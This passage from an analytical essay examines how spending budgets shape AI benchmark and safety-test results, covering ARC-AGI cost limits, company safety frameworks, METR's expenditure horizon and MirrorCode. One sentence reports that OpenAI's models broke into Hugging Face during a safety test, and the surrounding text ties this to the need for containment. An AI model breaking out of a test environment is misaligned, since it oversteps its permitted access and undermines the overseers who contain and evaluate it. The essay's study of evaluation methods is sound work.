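Defenders of cost measurement can accept most of this objection, because a safety test can record what an agent spends without limiting it. Testers also need that record to interpret a failure.

Small budgets are also useful in safety testing. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to test models at both large and small budgets, because large budgets show what well-resourced groups could do and small ones show what everyone else could do. Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference.

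| Spent per attempt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 60% |

A test with a $1,000 spending limit would rate models X and Y as equally dangerous. But a teenager could afford several attempts with Y, and a criminal could use Y against a hundred targets for the price of one attempt with X. A company might reasonably restrict Y more tightly, even though Y's best performance is no better than X's.

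Safety testers have a reason to reduce an agent's cost as well as measure it, which the common form of this reply overlooks. To learn who could afford an attack, they have to find out how cheaply a competent attacker could carry it out. A wasteful scaffold would make a dangerous ability look more expensive than it is, and the choice of scaffold might matter as much for hacking as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Searching for accurate, cheap designs can therefore be part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

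As AISI points out, falling prices mean that a high-budget test today gives some idea of what a low budget will buy later. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate an attack that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year. The fall could be much slower for hacking, but the test is still useful to a company that will keep selling its model or plans to release the weights.

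However, testers have limited resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and soaring compute costs were putting pressure on them, and that some had far less time to study models before release. AISI's prices suggest that 50 million tokens per attempt is affordable for short hacking tasks, but longer tasks can require many more. AISI notes that one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild whole programs. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a single attempt of that size would cost $1,200.

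AISI suggests looking for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Testers could start with a modest budget and raise it only on tasks where agents are still succeeding close to the limit. This saves money on benchmarks such as HealthBench, where more tokens barely improve results. But it could miss tasks that agents can solve only with a very large budget, so testers also need to try a few of the hardest tasks at the highest budget, regardless of earlier results.

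A tester who gives a capable agent more time and tokens needs strong containment as well as a larger budget. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

### What company frameworks require

Two leading companies recognize the problem in their frameworks but don't set a budget. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) states that the company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests, depending on the threat, but doesn't specify how much is appropriate. In a note on tests of AI research ability, the company accepts that other groups may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that risk assessments need to be conservative.

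Some of its thresholds depend on resources, though. The threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors", so a test of it should include budgets such people could afford. One threshold for AI research applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a total cost close to that of the human team. An agent that could do the work at a hundred times the cost would not meet it. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also describes studying how far AI could reduce the cost of serious cyberattacks. In each of these cases, evaluators need to know the cost as well as the score to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

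OpenAI deals with the uncertainty differently. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the same principle from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy. The principle is sound and partly answers Brown's complaint, because a company that follows it won't mistake a model's failure on a test for proof of safety. But the lower bound may be far below the model's real ability if the test cost $2, and close to it if the test cost $2,000. The new framework's chapter on risk assessment doesn't give a budget that would let readers tell which is the case.

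OpenAI has had an opportunity to add one. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber risk.

A single dollar limit for all safety tests would be a mistake, because it would soon be out of date and would suit some threats much better than others. A framework could instead name the kind of user each threshold is about, require tests at a budget that user could afford, and give the agent feedback only where that user could check its answers. For threats from governments, the company would have to keep raising the budget until scores stopped improving or it ran out of money for testing. If the money ran out first, the company would have to report that it had not found the point where scores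 level off.

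## Can a ranking that rewards cheap agents hide what AI can do?

A company may release a dangerous model if the spending limit in its safety test is too low. In an ordinary ranking, readers who see only cheap agents may mistake the best of these for the best agent possible. A forecaster might then predict that an ability will arrive years later than it does, or a researcher might abandon a method that needed a larger budget to work.

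### When the order reverses

Some models gain much more from extra spending than others, so their ranking can change as the budget grows. Suppose a benchmark tests two models at three levels of spending.

| Spent per task | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% |
| $10 | 55% | 50% |
| $100 | 60% | 70% |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to M's score and 20 points to N's. If both keep gaining at these rates, their score–cost curves cross at the spending *x* where

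50 + 5 log₁₀ *x* = 30 + 20 log₁₀ *x*

This gives log₁₀ *x* = 20/15, or about $22 per task. M is more accurate below that amount and N above it.

Suppose a benchmark compares two agents, M and N. M is more accurate at any budget up to $10, but N gets the highest score when it is run at $100. The Pareto frontier would include N's $100 result, because a result drops off the frontier only if another result is at least as accurate and costs no more. A $10 spending cap would hide what N can do, because nobody would run it at $100 and every result on the frontier would be M's.

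A prize for accuracy per dollar would hide N even if someone ran it at $100, because N would earn 0.7 points per dollar and M, which costs $1, earns 50 points per dollar. Expensive results can also be missing when no rule excludes them. The HAL team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because testing it would have cost about $20,000.

### What ARC-AGI's spending limit left out

ARC Prize, whose leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, faced this problem in December 2024. OpenAI had asked it to test a preview of o3 on 100 hidden puzzles from the first ARC-AGI. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-4o and o1 had scored 5% and 32% on the benchmark.

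ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at $26 per puzzle. This was within the leaderboard's cost limit and put o3 in first place. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 87.5%, but each puzzle cost $4,560 and the whole run cost $456,000.

The limit hid fairly little in this case. ARC Prize announced both scores together, and most of the improvement over o1 came within the limit. Someone who looked only at the leaderboard would have underestimated o3 by 12 points. The expensive run also led ARC Prize to require a cost figure with every score it reports.

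The limit was less firm than it looked, though, because o3 had no official price. ARC Prize first put the expensive configuration at about $3,000 per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised the estimate to possibly $30,000, based on o1-pro's price. The current figure of $4,560 uses o3-pro's price. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), puts even the cheaper configuration at $200 per puzzle. At that price, the 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000, twice the limit, so a different guess about o3's price could have kept the 75.7% score off the leaderboard too.

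Similar scores soon became much cheaper. By November 2025, according to the same post, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per puzzle, about a fiftieth of what o3 had cost for a similar score. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched o3's 87.5% for an estimated $44 per puzzle, about a hundredth of what o3 had cost at that score.

Part of this drop may come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning, although its prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The organization concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. The o3 preview had a similar advantage, since OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles.

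The gap between cheap and expensive systems was wider on the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 Kaggle competition, which allowed well under a dollar of computing per puzzle. The table compares its result with the best that ARC Prize had verified outside the competition by early December 2025, and with that of Gemini 3 Pro on its own.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
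|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 |

All four are on the frontier, so the whole table would not mislead readers. But someone who followed only the competition would have thought AI could solve a quarter of the puzzles when it could already solve more than half. The comparison is approximate because ARC Prize keeps a separate set of hidden puzzles for the competition.

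NVIDIA announced that its small model had "outperformed far larger, more expensive models on the same benchmark". Some large models had scored below 24%, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had not. A reader could easily have taken the announcement to mean that spending more no longer helped.

A year later, the cheap systems had beaten all of these results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. Their systems can run offline, without calling a company's model. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) still judged that a system accurate and efficient enough for the Grand Prize would depend on fundamental science and new ideas.

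This is good evidence for efficiency prizes, since the competition rewarded cheap systems and eventually got very capable ones. It also shows why expensive results should be reported alongside cheap ones. In December 2025, Poetiq's 54% was a better guide to what a cheap system would score in a year than NVARC's 24%, although even 54% turned out to be far too low.

ARC Prize still publishes results from runs that exceed its cost limit. In September 2026, its announcement *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The stated rule would keep that run off the leaderboard, so anyone who wants to know the best score has to read the announcements as well. ARC Prize could easily list such runs on the leaderboard in a separate, unranked category.

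### How soon does an expensive result become cheap?

If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in one year and $6 in two. More generally, if the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *c* to *b* is

*t* = log(*c*/*b*) / log *r*

At the 13-fold rate, a cost of $1,000 takes 1.8 years to fall to $10. A forecaster who follows only a benchmark with a $10 cap would therefore learn of an ability almost two years later than one who sees results at $1,000.

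The delay depends heavily on the rate, so the table adds two slower estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found the 4.7-fold rate for SWE-bench Verified, with very wide uncertainty. Toby Ord assumed the 4-fold rate in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), a Forethought essay on o3.

| Yearly fall in cost | $1,000 after one year | After two years | Time to reach $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77 | $6 | 1.8 years |
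| 4.7-fold | $213 | $45 | 3.0 years |
| 4-fold | $250 | $63 | 3.3 years |

Ord expected the cost of achieving o3's high score to fall 1,000-fold in about five years, to roughly the cost of a person's work. If the estimate for Deep Think is right, the first 100-fold drop took only 11 months, compared with more than three years at Ord's rate.

The cost of other tasks could fall much more slowly. The 13-fold figure comes from mathematics and science questions and games, in which a better model may need far less reasoning to find the same short answer. Even a very good agent has to write all of the code for a large program, which limits how far its token use can fall.

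A run may also have costs other than tokens. In METR's study of AI research, experiments on rented graphics processors made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. According to Ord's essay, computing hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Suppose a $10,000 run spends $2,000 on tokens and $8,000 on processors. If, over a year, tokens for the same work became 13 times cheaper and processor time 1.4 times cheaper, the run would then cost about $5,900, making it only 1.7 times cheaper. The cost would fall faster if the agent learned to do fewer experiments.

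Finally, a forecaster who uses a single rate assumes that every score gets cheaper by the same factor. METR points out that new models seem to improve most at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A forecaster can't work out how fast such a score is getting cheaper until at least two models have reached it.

### What large budgets reveal

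AISI raised budgets mainly to look for dangerous abilities. Two other projects used large budgets to study how well agents do ordinary research and programming.

METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a problem. In METR's experience, agents do better than people on small budgets but stop improving sooner. The two score–cost curves therefore cross, and above the crossing point the money is better spent on a person. In symbols, if *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score and *s*ₕ(*x*) the human's after spending *x*, the expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which

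*s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*)

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind every improvement. METR concluded that making training 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500.

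METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve a version that trained in about 86 seconds. The agents often recorded gains that came only from lucky measurements, so METR reran their solutions many times. In the reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. A person would be expected to make training about 4% faster with $10,000.

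METR's figures also contain a real case of crossing curves. METR recalculated the horizons at $1,000 and $10,000 per 1% to see how much the results depended on the estimate of human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

At its horizon, an agent has achieved exactly as much as a human would for the same money, so each horizon gives one point on the agent's curve. A human gains 1% per $1,000, so GPT-5.5, with a horizon of $160, had gained 0.16% for $160, slightly more than Opus 4.8 had at that point. By $3,300, Opus 4.8 had gained 1.3% and was clearly ahead. An evaluation that stopped at $160 would have ranked GPT-5.5 higher.

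GPT-5.5's early lead was at most 0.04 percentage points, or about three hundredths of a second of training time, so it could easily be due to chance. The later results matter more, because a test with a small budget would have missed nearly all the progress either model made.

Testing with a large budget also showed where progress stopped. Opus 4.8 had gained 1.3% at $3,300 and only 1.44% at $14,400, its horizon in the last row. Expensive tests can therefore lower expectations as well as raise them. The project's maintainer thought that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The rest included tricks that worked only for this target.

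The horizons are rough because they depend on two people's memories of their work and on a scaffold that METR considers inefficient. They are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and companies have released stronger models since. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. Evaluators could then compare how much an agent and a person each need to spend to reach the same score.

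Epoch AI and METR built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark for even larger jobs. An agent can run an existing program and read its documentation, but has no access to its source code or the internet. The agent has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output on every test, including hidden ones. The original study allowed up to a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs.

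Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. It failed one of 2,001 tests, so the attempt doesn't strictly count as a success, but Epoch AI considers the result nearly perfect. The group estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At $150 an hour, METR's figure for NanoGPT, and 40 hours a week, the engineer's work would cost between $12,000 and $102,000.

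Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped Opus 4.7 after 4% of the spending it needed to finish the job. The benchmark would have recorded a failure, even though the agent could do the job for about 2% of the lowest estimate of the cost of having a human do it. A benchmark with tasks of very different sizes therefore needs higher limits for larger tasks.

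Because the original programs are open source, the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI looked for signs that the models had memorized the programs. It found that agents had rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. Memorization may have helped, but it is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results.

Even a generous benchmark has to limit each attempt. One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so it would have cut that attempt off. The leaderboard gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If every attempt cost as much as gotree did, testing one model would cost about $22,600, more than half the cost of HAL's entire first study.

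### When spending looks like progress

Expensive results can also make AI look better than it is. In his essay on o3, Ord criticized charts that plot scores against cost on a logarithmic scale. A steady gain appears on these charts as a straight line going up, even though each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the cost by ten.

o3's own results show how much the scale matters. The expensive configuration used about 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of 5.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, solving the remaining 12.5% of the puzzles would cost over $1 million per puzzle. On a logarithmic chart, the step to that point would look only about as long as the step between o3's two configurations.

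Repeated guessing can produce the same straight line. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a study in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Over much of the range, the models' scores also rose in a straight line with the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. A chart like OpenAI's therefore can't show whether a model reasons well or has just had many chances.

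Ord also objected to how people compared o3 with o1. The score had risen from 32% to 88% in about three months, but the cheaper version of o3 used over ten times as much computation as the cheaper version of o1, and the expensive version over 1,000 times as much. Since nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost, readers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from higher spending. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

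ARC Prize argued the opposite, that no amount of computation would have produced these scores with GPT-4. Later results partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per puzzle, about a tenth of the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people, so such scores clearly didn't require enormous spending. But Ord was right about what the evidence could show in December 2024, when the high score was a preview of what would later be affordable.

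Ord later tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how much better the new model would be if it wrote no more than the old one, then attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

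| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, and users pay for those tokens every time they run the model. Ord's method resembles the comparison of agents with simple strategies at equal cost. It shows that when only accuracy is reported, gains from extra spending can be mistaken for a better model.

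However, the split is less clear than the percentages make it look. The old model might not have gained 28 points from writing 30 times as much, because the new training taught Sonnet to use long reasoning well. Some of the gain that Ord attributes to spending therefore also depends on the training. The analysis covers only one pair of models from one company, both now old.

High spending also means different things on different tasks. o3's expensive configuration cost about 900 times as much as a person on the same puzzle, while Opus 4.7's $251 was a small fraction of a programmer's pay. Plotting cost as a share of what a human would charge shows whether an agent spends more because it takes on larger jobs or spends more on the same job.

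Ord recommends that charts of scores against cost cover old and new models over overlapping ranges of spending, and include curves for simple repeated attempts and for people. He considers a new model a modest advance if it reaches the same scores at a cost that is lower by a constant factor. He is more impressed by a curve that rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score. By that standard, model N in the invented example is a bigger advance than model M, yet a ranking with a $10 cap would put M first.
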